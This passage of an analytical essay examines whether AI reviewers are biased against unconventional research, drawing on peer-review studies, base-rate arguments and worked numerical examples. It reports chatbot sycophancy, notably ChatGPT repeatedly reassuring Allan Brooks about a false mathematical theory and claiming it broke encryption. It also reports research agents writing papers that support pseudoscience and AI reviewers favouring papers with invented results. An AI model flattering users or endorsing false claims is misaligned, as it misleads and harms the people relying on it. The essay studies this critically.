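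Sinhahajari and colleagues tried to measure the narrowness. Textual similarity didn't capture it, because the reference questions were closer in wording to the earlier papers than the generated ones were. So they asked the AI judges how "source-bound" each question was, meaning how far it stayed within one earlier paper, dataset or metric. The verdicts reversed, with Gemini judging the reference question less source-bound in 82% of the same 50 cases and DeepSeek in 90%. The models could apparently detect the fault that bothered the experts, but their novelty scores didn't reflect it.

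The team also reports that these verdicts on narrowness matched Expert 1's choices in 72% to 76% of cases, which it takes as strong agreement. But Expert 1 chose the reference 78% of the time. Even if those choices were unrelated to the judges' verdicts from case to case, they would match Gemini's about 65% of the time and DeepSeek's about 71%. Agreement with Expert 2 was only 46% to 50%, about what chance would produce. The judges and the experts therefore share an overall preference for the reference questions, but there is little evidence that narrowness explains which questions the experts preferred in particular cases.

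In a last experiment, which bears more closely on unconventional ideas, the team removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt that generated the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote broader ones. Their average score for being source-bound fell from 1.00 to 0.47, matching the reference questions' score. But when Gemini judged the new questions, their score fell from 2.39 to 1.90 for originality and from 1.81 to 1.46 for non-obviousness. On a fresh sample of 50, the experts still preferred the reference questions (62% and 56%).

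The judge gave higher novelty scores to narrow questions than to broad ones. Specific questions may sound more original because a broad question resembles many others. This generosity needn't benefit unconventional research, since a small variation on one earlier paper can score high on novelty without challenging anything. The reference questions come from well-cited published papers, all in computer science, so they aren't a sample of unconventional ideas either. Only two experts judged each set.

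### Rewarding style over substance

Fluent writing may also lead AI critics to accept weak ideas. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 15 versions of each of 600 ideas from conference papers. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by adding grand claims about the future, sounding more confident or emphasizing novelty more. Others changed the substance by adding useful information, introducing a logical flaw, or removing the supporting content while keeping the persuasive language.

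Four general-purpose judges gave the better version a higher score in only 50.4% of the pairs that differed in substance. When a strong idea in plain language competed with a weak one in persuasive language, the strong idea won 55.4% of the time. Ties count as failures, so a judge that gave every idea the same mark would get 0%, and a score near 50% is not equivalent to tossing a coin. Results also varied enormously between judges. Without any background literature, the small Qwen3.5-4B picked the strong idea over the persuasive one 94% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so 1% of the time. Three of the six judges in the full study are Llama-3.1-8B or models built on it, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

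Changes of style affected scores for clarity and feasibility most. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, a change of style also altered 4.6% of the places in the top five and 15.9% of the places in the top 30. Some of these changes may be justified, because the rewriting sometimes changed the idea itself. Human annotators found that the versions with the most hype preserved the scientific substance in 87.5% of the cases they checked.

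Telling the judges to watch for style barely helped. Adding a separately trained model that identified each text's style and warned the judge about it raised the strong idea's win rate from 55.4% to 89.9%. With this help, the judges also identified the better substance in 75.9% of pairs. For unconventional ideas, the remaining errors may give too much credit to a crank who writes confidently and too little to an outsider who has a good idea but can't write in the field's usual style. The preference for papers written by language models that *LLM-REVal* found in its simulation may be related.

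### Could AI offset the conservatism of human gatekeepers?

Some researchers see an opportunity in AI critics that approve work more readily than humans do. Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega (2026), in *AI as a Tool to Counteract Anti-Innovative Scientific Systems*, argue that human peer review works well for incremental research but tends to restrict work that departs from the dominant framework. An AI critic has no career to protect and doesn't get tired. They propose that it separately score methodological soundness, conceptual originality, interdisciplinary integration and long-term potential. If a manuscript had incomplete evidence but a very original idea, the system would flag it as "high-risk, high-reward", and a human editor would decide what to do with it. They would also train the models on papers that were rejected at first and later became influential.

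One existing attempt to use AI in this spirit is QED Science's "The 1%", a list of the year's top life-science preprints ranked entirely by AI scores. In *My Peer Review of The 1%*, Blekhman describes the list's aim as evaluating research on its merits instead of by journal or institutional prestige, and shares that aim. Li, Zhao and Sun conclude that AI can serve as a "less biased" additional reviewer, despite the leniency they found.

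Separate scores are sensible because a single recommendation can hide the reason for a rejection. But to help an editor find a neglected breakthrough, the originality score must distinguish original work from ordinary work, and generosity alone doesn't do this. In the study of research questions, GPT-5.5's best questions averaged 2.79 out of 3 for originality, so a flag based on such scores would apply to almost everything. The experts' preferences suggest that it would also apply to the wrong work.

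Riera and Rodríguez de la Vega also worry that a model trained mainly on prominent journals could inherit human conservatism. Their remedy depends on the choice of training data, and they report no experiment that tests it.

### A generous critic can still rank unconventional work lower

Score inflation can hide a conservatism bias. Suppose an AI critic scores four papers whose true quality is known, two conventional and two unconventional. It adds 3 points to every paper and then takes 1.5 points off the unconventional ones. In the equation for a critic's score, a is 3, b is 1 and c is −1.5.

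| Paper | Type | True quality | AI score | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Conventional | 6 | 9 | +3 |
| B | Unconventional | 6 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| C | Conventional | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| D | Unconventional | 5 | 6.5 | +1.5 |

The critic scores every paper higher than it deserves, by an average of 2.25 points. A study that compared only the averages would correctly conclude that the critic is too generous, but it would miss that the critic ranks C above B, although B is the better paper.

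Whether this harms B depends on how people use the scores. If a journal accepts every paper with a score of at least 6, it accepts all four, and its mistake is to accept C and D. If a conference has room for only two papers, it takes A and C, and B loses its place to a weaker conventional paper. A researcher who asked about B in a chat would hear that the idea is good and have no reason to suspect a bias.

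Correcting the generosity can expose the bias. Suppose the journal subtracts 2.25 from every score to correct the inflation. A then has 6.75, C has 5.75, B has 5.25 and D has 4.25. The pass mark is still 6, so the journal accepts only A and falsely rejects B. Likewise, a developer who makes a critic stricter across the board could turn a hidden disadvantage into rejections without adding bias.

There are some signs that real critics have both faults. *Pre-review to Peer review* reports that AI reviewers gave scores 3 to 5 points higher than human reviewers did and were poor at recognizing disruptive and novel work. In the ICLR 2026 comparison, GPT and Claude scored the papers chosen for talks lower than the human reviewers did, but their scores for the other papers were close to the human scores. The papers chosen for talks aren't necessarily unconventional. Conferences also choose them partly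 because their human scores were high, so a new human reviewer would probably have scored them somewhat lower too.

The failure to mention missing novelty that Shin and colleagues found could have a similar effect, even without any hostility to new ideas. Suppose human reviewers take a point off derivative papers and an AI critic doesn't. Original papers then lose the one-point advantage they had with human reviewers. If places are limited, some of them will lose their places to derivative papers, even though the critic made no objection to them.

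## The view that rejecting most unconventional ideas is justified caution

Most claims to have overturned a field turn out to be wrong, so a critic has reason to doubt the next one before reading it. Defenders of this caution argue that a low rating for an unconventional idea can reflect knowledge of the base rate, the share of such ideas that are sound.

Mathematics offers clear examples of failed claims, because experts can often find the exact error. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) mentions two. One was Deolalikar's claimed solution to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. The other was Gerhard Opfer's claimed proof of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a simple rule for turning one whole number into another.

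The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gets many such papers. In early 2008, several people asked him about a preprint on comparing the structure of two networks. He hadn't read it, and replied that it had not crossed his plausibility threshold. Three commenters thought the paper looked good, but its author later withdrew it. Aaronson's *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* lists warning signs that a reader can check for in ten minutes. A proof is suspect if the same argument would also prove something false, or if it conflicts with a known impossibility result that the paper never mentions. Aaronson once spent four months proving an impossibility result and later used it to reject papers without reading them. The gluon paper would pass this test because it identifies where the textbook argument stops applying.

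### Amateur theories and the chatbots that endorse them

Chatbots have made the argument from base rates more pressing. In the LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, eggsyntax (2025) warns that many more people have been fooled into believing they made a breakthrough than have made one. The typical case is a theory of physics, mathematics or consciousness, developed in a long conversation with a chatbot by someone with no published research in the area. The post describes scientists as "flooded" with such claims but gives no figures. It also warns against dismissing an idea just because a language model helped to produce it.

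Repositories, which host papers before peer review, are receiving more papers of every kind. arXiv, the main repository for physics and mathematics, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. Since October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. The Insider (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Hahnel (2026), in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?*, says that Figshare, another repository, also receives chatbot conversations presented as papers. But he defends people's freedom to share a theory that may be wrong,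 and thinks the harder problem is who will check it.

None of this gives a base rate for unconventional ideas. The arXiv figures also cover professional work and don't show how many of the extra papers challenge accepted views. Cohen reports in *AI is flooding peer review* that the management journal *Organization Science* found higher rejection rates for submissions with more AI-written text. That finding concerns how authors wrote their papers, and rejection by human reviewers doesn't prove that a paper is unsound.

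There is better evidence that endorsing a bad theory can hurt the person who proposed it. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto who had not finished high school, spent 300 hours over three weeks discussing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, found that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. ChatGPT claimed to have used his theory to break standard encryption, so he contacted security agencies. He skipped meals and neglected his work. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the newspaper, said the material blurred the technical and informal meanings of words. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is suing OpenAI.

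Other people have had similar experiences. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) says a group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long chatbot conversations left people confident of outlandish beliefs, including supposed mathematical discoveries. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), one user decided to tell space agencies about a discovery, and the chatbot responded with flattery.

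Such conversations seem to make up a small share of all chatbot use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. These include persecution stories and spiritual claims, so severe cases involving scientific theories must be rarer still. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even a very low rate can mean many cases.

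AI research agents will also write up nonsense on request. *PseudoBench* (2026) gave seven agents 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, and told them to write a full research paper supporting each one. One agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the others on GPT-5.4. The agents almost never refused openly, and their average time per paper ranged from 3.5 to 14 minutes. They preserved claims about physics, engineering and earth science more faithfully than claims about mathematics or mysticism, perhaps because mathematical errors are easier to check and mystical claims look less like science.

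No agent scored above 27.4 out of 100 for resistance, which is 100 minus the average of three scores for the report's quality, its faithfulness to the claim and its persuasiveness. However, a well-written report that refuted the claim could get 100 for quality and zero for the other two, and its resistance would be only 67. The agents were also following instructions to support the claims, so the test measures willingness to help more than judgement. The benchmark deliberately leaves out frontier hypotheses and real scientific disputes, so it can't show whether the same agents would reject an unconventional idea that was sound.

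### Why accuracy rewards rejecting everything

Suppose 20 of 1,000 unconventional ideas are sound. One critic rejects all 1,000. A second critic examines each idea and passes 16 of the sound ones and 98 of the 980 flawed ones.

| | Critic that rejects everything | Critic that examines each idea |
|---|---|---|
| Sound ideas passed | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Flawed ideas passed | 0 of 980 | 98 of 980 |
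| Correct verdicts | 980 | 898 |
| Chance that a passed idea is sound | No ideas passed | 14% |

The first critic is right 98% of the time but finds none of the sound ideas, while the second is right about 90% of the time and finds most of them. Of the 114 ideas the second critic approves, 16 are sound, so its approval raises the chance that an idea is sound from 2% to 14%. Most of the ideas it approves are still flawed, so its approval should mean only that an idea is worth checking. Even if ChatGPT had been a much better critic, Brooks would have needed to be told that its approval meant no more than that.

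Anyone choosing between the two critics by accuracy would choose the one that never looks at the ideas. If p is the share of ideas that are sound, the first critic is right with probability 1 − p and the second with probability 0.8p + 0.9(1 − p). The second is more accurate only if p is above 1/9 (about 11%). The test by Shin and colleagues has a more extreme version of this problem because it used only rejected papers.

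One remedy is to measure accuracy on sound and flawed ideas separately and average the two rates. The critic that rejects everything then gets 50%, because it judges all of the flawed ideas correctly and none of the sound ones, while the other critic gets 85%.

The 2% in this example is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure. It would also vary with the kind of idea. An amateur's theory of everything, written with a chatbot, is much less likely to be sound than a surprising calculation by four specialists, though both could count as unconventional. A critic would be mistaken to judge the specialists' calculation by the base rate for amateur theories, even if that rate were accurate.

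### When an idea deserves a closer look

A low chance of being right doesn't settle whether to check an idea, because the possible gain may be large. Let C be the cost of checking it, and B the gain if it is sound, after paying for the check. With probability p the checker gains B, and with probability 1 − p the checker loses C. Checking is worthwhile on average if

p × B − (1 − p) × C > 0

which rearranges to

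p > C / (B + C)

If C is 1 and B is 100, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Each of the 1,000 ideas in the example has a 2% chance of being sound, so all of them are worth checking, even though 980 are flawed. Checking them all would gain 20 × 100 − 980 × 1 = 1,020 units, while rejecting them all would gain nothing. Checking only the 114 ideas that the second critic passes would gain 16 × 100 − 98 = 1,502 units. Four of the 886 ideas it rejects are sound, but that is about 0.5%, which is below the threshold, so it makes sense not to check them.

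Filtering matters more when the prize is smaller. If B is 20, the threshold rises to almost 5%. Checking every idea would then lose 580 units, while checking only those the second critic passes would still gain 222.

Adding many bad ideas has a similar effect. Suppose another 1,000 ideas arrive, all flawed, while B is still 100. The chance that any one idea is sound falls to 1%, barely above the threshold, and the gain from checking everything drops from 1,020 units to 20. If the second critic passes a tenth of the new ideas, filtering first still gains 1,402 units. So a large number of amateur theories is a good reason to screen submissions, but it also makes a critic that can tell sound ideas from flawed ones more valuable.

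Aaronson's caution depends heavily on C, which for him was hours of an expert's time. He said that if he read every such paper, he would have no time for anything else. An AI critic that has already received the paper doesn't need those hours, and the AI reviews at AAAI-26 cost less than a dollar each. If using AI lowered C from 1 to 0.1, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%, and ideas that a busy mathematician would be right to ignore could deserve a reading. This only works if the reading is a real check, because running an experiment or asking a specialist still takes as much time and money as before.

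In private conversation, C may need to include harm to the user. If encouraging someone to pursue a flawed theory causes 10 units of harm through lost work and distress, the threshold rises to 10/110, or about 9%. But much of that harm comes from telling the person the theory is right, and a critic can suggest a test without saying that.

### "Unlikely" and "flawed" are different claims

In 2017, the German mathematician Blum released a proposed proof about P versus NP. According to Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man*, Aaronson said he would bet $200,000 that it would not last. Alexander Razborov, whose earlier paper Blum had built on, reportedly found that the proof's main argument contradicted one of his own key assumptions.

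Aaronson was stating a low prior, a judgement of how likely the claim was to be true before anyone had examined it in detail. Such a judgement can be reasonable even if the claim turns out to be true, since one in every 50 ideas with a 2% chance of being sound should be sound. Razborov was pointing to a flaw, and he would have been wrong if the proof had not contained the contradiction. Aaronson distinguishes between low priors and flaws in his list of warning signs, where he says that a paper can fail some of his tests without being wrong.

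The same distinction applies to AI critics. A critic that replies "claims like this rarely hold up, and I haven't found an error" may be describing its evidence accurately. But if it replies "your third equation is wrong" when the equation is fine, it has made an error, however rarely such claims hold up. If a student had shown a critic the gluon claim, the critic would have been justified in saying that the claim conflicted with the textbooks and was probably wrong, but not in inventing a mistake in the student's algebra.

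Brooks eventually got both kinds of statement in a single reply. He described his theory to Google's Gemini in a new conversation, and it put the chance that the claims were true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". This was stated as a low prior, and it was reasonable for a theory that supposedly led to levitation machines. But Gemini also described the story as an example of a chatbot's false narratives, before anyone had shown it where the mathematics failed. That description was correct, and it helped Brooks more than weeks of reassurance had. If his idea had been equally strange but sound, the low prior could still have been reasonable, but the description would have been false.

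An invented flaw also misleads whoever reads the review next. Suppose an editor gives an idea a 2% chance of being sound, or odds of 1 to 49. The critic reports an error, and the editor believes that such reports are ten times as common for flawed ideas as for sound ones. The odds fall to 1 to 490, or about 0.2%, well below the 1% threshold, so the editor drops the idea. But if the critic reported an error only because the idea was unconventional, the report contained no new information, and the editor has counted the base rate twice.

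Institutions differ in whether they require evidence of a specific fault before excluding someone's work. arXiv suspends authors for a year over unchecked AI output, but only on what its scientific director calls "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist, which anyone can verify (CERN Courier, 2026). Physics Forums, a discussion site, bans all unpublished theories. In the thread *Using AI to evaluate white papers?*, a user whose quantum theory had been removed from the site posted a chatbot's assessment of the theory as "intriguing" but speculative. The ban spares moderators from checking each theory, so a removal doesn't mean they found the theory wrong.

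### A justified low rating can still be a conservatism bias

Caution based on base rates can produce a conservatism bias. Suppose conventional papers have an average quality of 5 and unconventional papers an average of 3. A critic can't observe quality perfectly, so it gives equal weight to its own estimate of a paper and to the average for papers of that kind. If a conventional paper and an unconventional paper both have a true quality of 6, and the critic estimates both correctly, the conventional paper gets (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5 and the unconventional one gets (6 + 3)/2 = 4.5.

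The unconventional paper loses a point because other unconventional papers are weaker on average. This may still be the best policy for a critic that often misjudges papers, because relying on the group average makes its scores more accurate overall. So those who think AI critics are biased and those who think they are sensibly cautious could both be right about the same critic. They would disagree about whether good unconventional papers should receive lower scores for the sake of overall accuracy.

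The penalty for unconventional ideas should shrink as the evidence improves. If the critic can give 90% of the weight to its own reading, the two scores become 5.9 and 5.7, and the gap falls from 1 point to 0.2. Relying on the base rate is somewhat justified when the critic sees only a one-line summary, but taking off a point for a strange conclusion is not justified once it has verified every step of the proof.

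## Whether scores fall as research becomes less conventional

If AI critics penalise unconventional work, for good reasons or bad, their scores should fall as papers depart further from their field. *Pre-review to Peer review* looks for this pattern in 28,033 papers with 77,845 human reviews, mostly from machine-learning conferences between 2017 and 2023. Akella and colleagues had nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) read the full papers and score them from 1 to 10. For a smaller set of papers, they compared the scores with what happened after publication.

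The models' average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0, while human scores were mostly between 3 and 7. The paper reports that the models overestimated scores by 3 to 5 points, but its error figures imply a smaller overestimate. The average distance between a model's score and the human score was 2.1 points for the best model and 3.4 for the worst, and the average overestimate can't be larger than the average distance. The models missed by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans scored 3 or lower and by 0.6 to 1.0 on papers that humans scored 7 or higher, which is much the same pattern as a critic would produce by giving every paper an 8.

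A stricter prompt, with instructions to score most papers between 4 and 7 and reserve 9 and 10 for "paradigm-shifting" work, helped with the inflation. Combined with more reasoning effort, it cut the average error of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 1.9 points to 1.1, but did not improve agreement with the human reviewers. Akella and colleagues don't report whether disruptive papers gained from the new instructions.

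The main results are correlations, which run from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning that two quantities don't rise or fall together.

| Measured after publication or from the reference list | Correlation with model scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | −0.21 (gpt-oss-120b) | −0.09 |
| Conventionality | about 0.05 to 0.15 | −0.13 |
| "Novelty" | about 0.04 to 0.10 for most models | −0.10 |
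| Citations after five years | 0.21 (gpt-oss-120b) | 0.14 |

Human reviewers and models both gave lower scores to more disruptive papers, and the tendency was stronger in the models. The models also gave higher scores to papers that combine sources in familiar ways, while the human reviewers gave those papers lower scores. Akella and colleagues warn that AI reviewers could further marginalize disruptive ideas.

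The novelty figures may be unfavorable to unconventional research, even though they look favorable. The measure is based on the z values of citation pairs, which are low for novel papers unless researchers reverse the sign, as Li, Lin and Wu did. Akella and colleagues don't say whether they reversed it, and in one place they give the median z value, which measures conventionality, as their novelty measure.

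If the correlations used raw values, the models gave higher scores to less novel papers and the humans gave higher scores to more novel ones. This reading fits the rest of the table, where each group's novelty and conventionality correlations have the same sign, as one would expect from two points in the same list of z values. It would also mean that the models did not learn to favour familiar combinations from reviewers like these. If the sign was reversed, the models gave slightly higher scores to papers that were both novel and conventional, which is possible because the two measures describe different parts of the reference list.

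### How much the correlation with disruption explains

The square of the correlation between two quantities is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. Disruption accounts for only about 4% of the variation in gpt-oss-120b's scores (0.21² = 0.044) and less than 1% of the variation in human scores.

A weak correlation can still matter when a conference accepts few papers. Suppose scores and disruption both follow bell curves, and compare two papers, one a standard deviation more disruptive than average and the other a standard deviation less. If a conference accepts the top half by gpt-oss-120b's scores, the more disruptive paper has about a 42% chance of getting in and the less disruptive one about 58%. If it accepts only the top tenth, the chances are about 6% and 14%, so the less disruptive paper is more than twice as likely to get in. With the correlation for human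 scores, the chances of making the top tenth are about 8% and 12%.

A correlation of −0.21 is not trivial in this area, where correlations tend to be weak. *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes a system that writes and reviews its own papers, found that the scores of two human reviewers correlated at only 0.14 across 500 conference papers.

The comparison between gpt-oss-120b and the humans may be imprecise, because Akella and colleagues don't state how many papers had outcome data. For a later experiment on the same subset, they list 339 papers for gpt-oss-120b and 976 for a Qwen model. With 339 papers, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.31 to −0.11 for the model and from −0.20 to +0.02 for the humans, and the difference between them could plausibly be chance. With 976, chance would be an unlikely explanation. gpt-oss-120b also had the strongest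 negative correlation of the nine models, and the most extreme of nine results usually overstates the typical one.

The team's choice of papers is another problem. They describe the subset as containing highly cited papers that reviewers liked, highly cited papers that reviewers scored low, and less-cited papers that reviewers liked. They don't mention papers with low scores and few citations. If the subset has none, every low-scoring paper in it is highly cited, which distorts the human correlations with which the models are compared.

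Even a precise correlation would not establish a conservatism bias, because the more disruptive papers may have been worse. If gpt-oss-120b's scores correlate with human scores at 0.15, about the highest figure in the study, holding the human scores constant only moves the correlation from −0.21 to −0.20. But the human scores are so noisy that most of the differences in quality would remain after this adjustment. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.14, only about a third of the variation in the average of three reviews reflects anything the reviewers agree on.

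The correlation could also arise without any reaction to disruptive ideas. Papers with long reference lists tend to have lower disruption scores for arithmetical reasons, and Akella and colleagues suggest that models may reward wide coverage of the literature. A model that rated papers higher for having long reference lists would then appear to penalise disruption. The models are also newer than the papers, so they may recognise some famous ones from their training data, which could partly explain a correlation with later citations. Finally, if disruption scores take ten years or longer to settle, as Lin, Evans and Wu estimate, the scores of papers from 2017 to 2023 are provisional.

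The result may not carry over to other models either. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers. On average, Llama-3.3-70B scored ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points higher than the human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 scored them 0.54 points lower. Models that differ this much in their average scores could also differ in how they score disruptive work.

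### Papers that criticise their own field

*LLM-REVal* has some evidence on how AI critics treat papers that depart from their field by attacking its methods or assumptions. The study took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, ten from each of ten topics, and had a language model write papers from the same keywords. An AI review system then scored all the papers, using three reviewers, a senior reviewer and simulated author replies.

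AI reviewers favoured the AI-written paper in 66% of same-topic comparisons and the human paper in 26%. With an acceptance threshold of 6, 78% of the AI-written papers would have been accepted, compared with 49% of the human papers. But the system that wrote the AI papers ran no experiments and, to save time, predicted its results instead. In the 15 pairs where the AI reviewers most favoured the AI-written paper, people preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI-written one 33.3% of the time. A paper with invented results should not pass a test of soundness, so these findings are mainly evidence that AI reviewers accept papers they should reject.

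A language model then repeatedly revised the rejected papers in response to the reviews. The AI reviewers had accepted every AI-written paper after two revisions, but had still not accepted 5% of the human papers after five. The low-scoring human papers tended to discuss biases, risks, attacks on AI systems or the limitations of methods. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts scored lower, whereas AI-written papers with more such words scored higher, and their overall tone stayed positive. The AI reviewers may therefore have reacted more to how a paper framed its criticism than to its topic.

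The evidence that experts valued the persistently rejected papers is weak. Their real reviewers gave them about 5 out of 10, below the simulation's threshold, and ICLR accepted only one of them. There were at most five such papers, so a few ordinary mistakes could have produced the pattern.

Two other studies give the finding some support. Li, Xiong and colleagues found that score inflation was smaller, or varied more between models, for papers on AI safety and fairness than for papers in several other areas. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested a commercial scoring system on papers from ICLR 2026. The system gave the 24 papers on alignment, fairness, safety and privacy an average of 66.2 out of 100, and the conference had accepted 62% of them. It gave the 25 papers on generative models an average of 70.0, though the conference had accepted only 44%. Both groups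 are small, and safety research is an established subfield with its own conventions. Still, both studies' results point towards AI critics giving critical work lower scores than human judgments would suggest.

*LLM-REVal* also includes an experiment that comes closer to holding quality fixed. A language model reworded human papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to preserve the content. With 40% of the text reworded, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The change in style explains the rise, unless the rewording also made the papers clearer or altered their claims. Researchers could use the same method to test for conservatism bias by changing a paper's relation to accepted views while keeping its style the same.

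### Strong papers with gaps and tidy papers with little to add

Georgantas's study is useful because the models could not have memorised the outcomes. GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff is August 2025, and the conference released its decisions in January 2026. The sample contained 150 rejected papers, 100 accepted as posters and 50 accepted as talks (orals). Georgantas founded and runs the company that sells the system, AIPR, but he fixed the hypotheses and main measures before comparing any scores with decisions.

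The scores tracked the decisions fairly well. Given one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the system scored the accepted one higher about 82% of the time. Its scores were much less informative among accepted papers, where they correlated with reviewers' ratings at only 0.11. Other systems do worse even at telling accepted papers from rejected ones. *PRISM* (2026) tested five automated reviewers and found that almost every measure of their reviews was statistically indistinguishable between the two groups, whereas human reviewers found more critical flaws in the rejected papers.

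AIPR gives separate ratings for five qualities and combines them with fixed weights:

overall = (4 × novelty + 2 × rigour + 4 × applicability + 1 × clarity + 0.5 × citations) / 11.5

A paper that gains 10 points for novelty and loses 10 for rigour ends up 1.7 points higher. The formula therefore favours original work, but only if the model rates it as novel. Novelty was the least informative of the four usable ratings for telling accepted papers from rejected ones (the citation rating had a technical fault). Leaving novelty out barely changed the system's accuracy.

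Georgantas read the human reviews for some of AIPR's worst errors. AIPR gave 77 to a rejected paper whose method a reviewer called an "arguably trivial combination" of existing techniques. It gave 74 and 75 to two papers that the conference chose for talks, and criticized both for theoretical claims that went beyond what the argument supported. Human reviewers noticed similar problems but forgave them. One called the theory "a bit specious" and still gave the paper 10.

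These examples don't show that AIPR scores ideas lower for being unconventional. The objections to the two talks were genuine, and nobody classified the three papers by how far they departed from their fields. The gaps of two or three points are also small. GPT-5.4's score varied by about that much between runs when Georgantas gave it a one-paragraph prompt, though AIPR's full procedure varied less. More than half of all talks were also in the top-scoring band.

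They do suggest how a critic could disadvantage new ideas without disliking them. The first paper on an idea often has gaps because nobody has had time to fill them, while the tenth paper on an established method can follow a known pattern. A critic that subtracts points for every gap but gives little credit for the size of the contribution will tend to prefer the tenth paper. This is hard to classify under the strict definition of conservatism bias because it depends on what "quality" means. The critic is right that the first paper is less sound, but if quality also includes significance, it has underrated a better paper.

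### Claiming novelty and judging it

Some evidence suggests that models reward novelty, or at least claims of novelty. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) looked at research covered by the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. ChatGPT gave higher average scores to abstracts with phrases that claim novelty in all four main groups of subjects. In 30 of 34 fields, the difference was larger for originality than for significance and rigour.

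The study doesn't establish that the phrases caused the higher scores, because papers that claim to be novel may really be more novel. The result still counts against the idea that models mark down anything presented as new. But claiming novelty is itself a convention. A model that gives higher scores to papers that claim novelty could favour an author who applies a standard method to a new dataset and calls the work novel over one who challenges a basic assumption but writes cautiously to avoid sounding like a crank.

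In *NovBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared what models and human reviewers write about the novelty of papers. They took 1,684 papers from a 2023 conference on language processing, extracted the sentences describing their contributions, and asked 19 models to assess the novelty.

The models mostly raised different points from the human reviewers. The best result covered only about 27% of the reviewers' comments on novelty, measured by similarity of meaning. GPT-4o praised papers about as often as the reviewers did, but made fewer negative comments and more neutral ones. SEA-S, a model with further training on peer reviews, made many more negative comments and sometimes seemed to invent faults. Training on human reviews may therefore make an AI critic harsher about novelty than the reviewers are. But the two models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate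 the effect of that training.

One of the benchmark's measures, which it calls correctness, needs care. It compares only the proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments:

correctness = 1 − (sum of the differences between the proportions) / 2

If the reviewers praise a paper's dataset and call its method derivative, a model that swaps the two judgments still gets a perfect score, because half the comments are positive in each case. The models also received only the authors' own claims, and most of the papers had been accepted. So *NovBench* shows that AI and human comments on novelty differ, but it doesn't test whether an AI critic would reject a sound paper for being too unusual.

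### Why famous rejected breakthroughs make a poor test

Testing AI critics on ideas that experts once dismissed and later accepted may not show how the critics treat unconventional research. A current model's training data includes many textbook accounts of Mendel's work on heredity, for example, so a favourable review of that work might reflect only the later acceptance those accounts describe.

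Disguising Mendel's work doesn't solve the problem. An experimenter could replace the peas with an invented plant, rewrite the text in modern English and remove the names, but the model might still recognise the work from the three-to-one ratio of traits. The experimenter could also ask the model which historical work the text resembles and discard the cases it identifies. Yet even if the model didn't identify Mendel's work, his conclusion, which was unconventional in 1865, would now agree with the genetics in its training data.

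As a result, a critic with an extreme conservatism bias could get a perfect score. Suppose the test also includes failed challenges to accepted science, such as cold fusion, so that a critic can't succeed by praising everything. A critic that always sides with today's textbooks would approve all the breakthroughs, which are now in the textbooks, and reject all the failures. Its score wouldn't show how it would treat a new challenge.

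A model trained only on text written before the breakthrough would avoid this problem. For Mendel, that means nothing later than 1865. There is far less text from that period, so the model might be a poor judge of any argument. Researchers would need to have it judge conventional papers from the same years too, to see whether it did worse on the unconventional ones. They would also need to keep later editions and modern introductions out of the training data.

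Recent results are easier to use. A model with a knowledge cutoff before February 2026 can't have memorised the gluon paper, and a proof establishes whether the result is correct. But it is hard to find enough cases, because a challenge to accepted views usually takes years to confirm, and by then newer models will have been trained on text about it. Mathematics, computer programs and simulations are the best sources, because people can check an answer without waiting for opinion in the field to change.

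### What a decisive test would need

None of the studies described so far varies how conventional an idea is while holding its quality fixed. A decisive test would do this, and would measure quality without relying on reviewers' opinions.

Researchers could do this with a simulated world, such as a computer model of an ecosystem, because they would know which claims about it were true. They could then prepare pairs of manuscripts with the same design, amount of data, length and style. The result would agree with the field's usual assumptions in one manuscript and contradict them in the other. Experts would need to confirm that only the second was surprising. Perplexity alone would not be a good enough check, since one unconventional sentence barely changes the average for a whole text.

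The test would also need flawed versions of both kinds of manuscript, with errors planted by the researchers. Suppose two AI critics accept the following shares:

| Manuscripts | Accepted by critic A | Accepted by critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, conventional | 80% | 80% |
| Flawed, conventional | 20% | 20% |
| Sound, unconventional | 60% | 60% |
| Flawed, unconventional | 8% | 40% |

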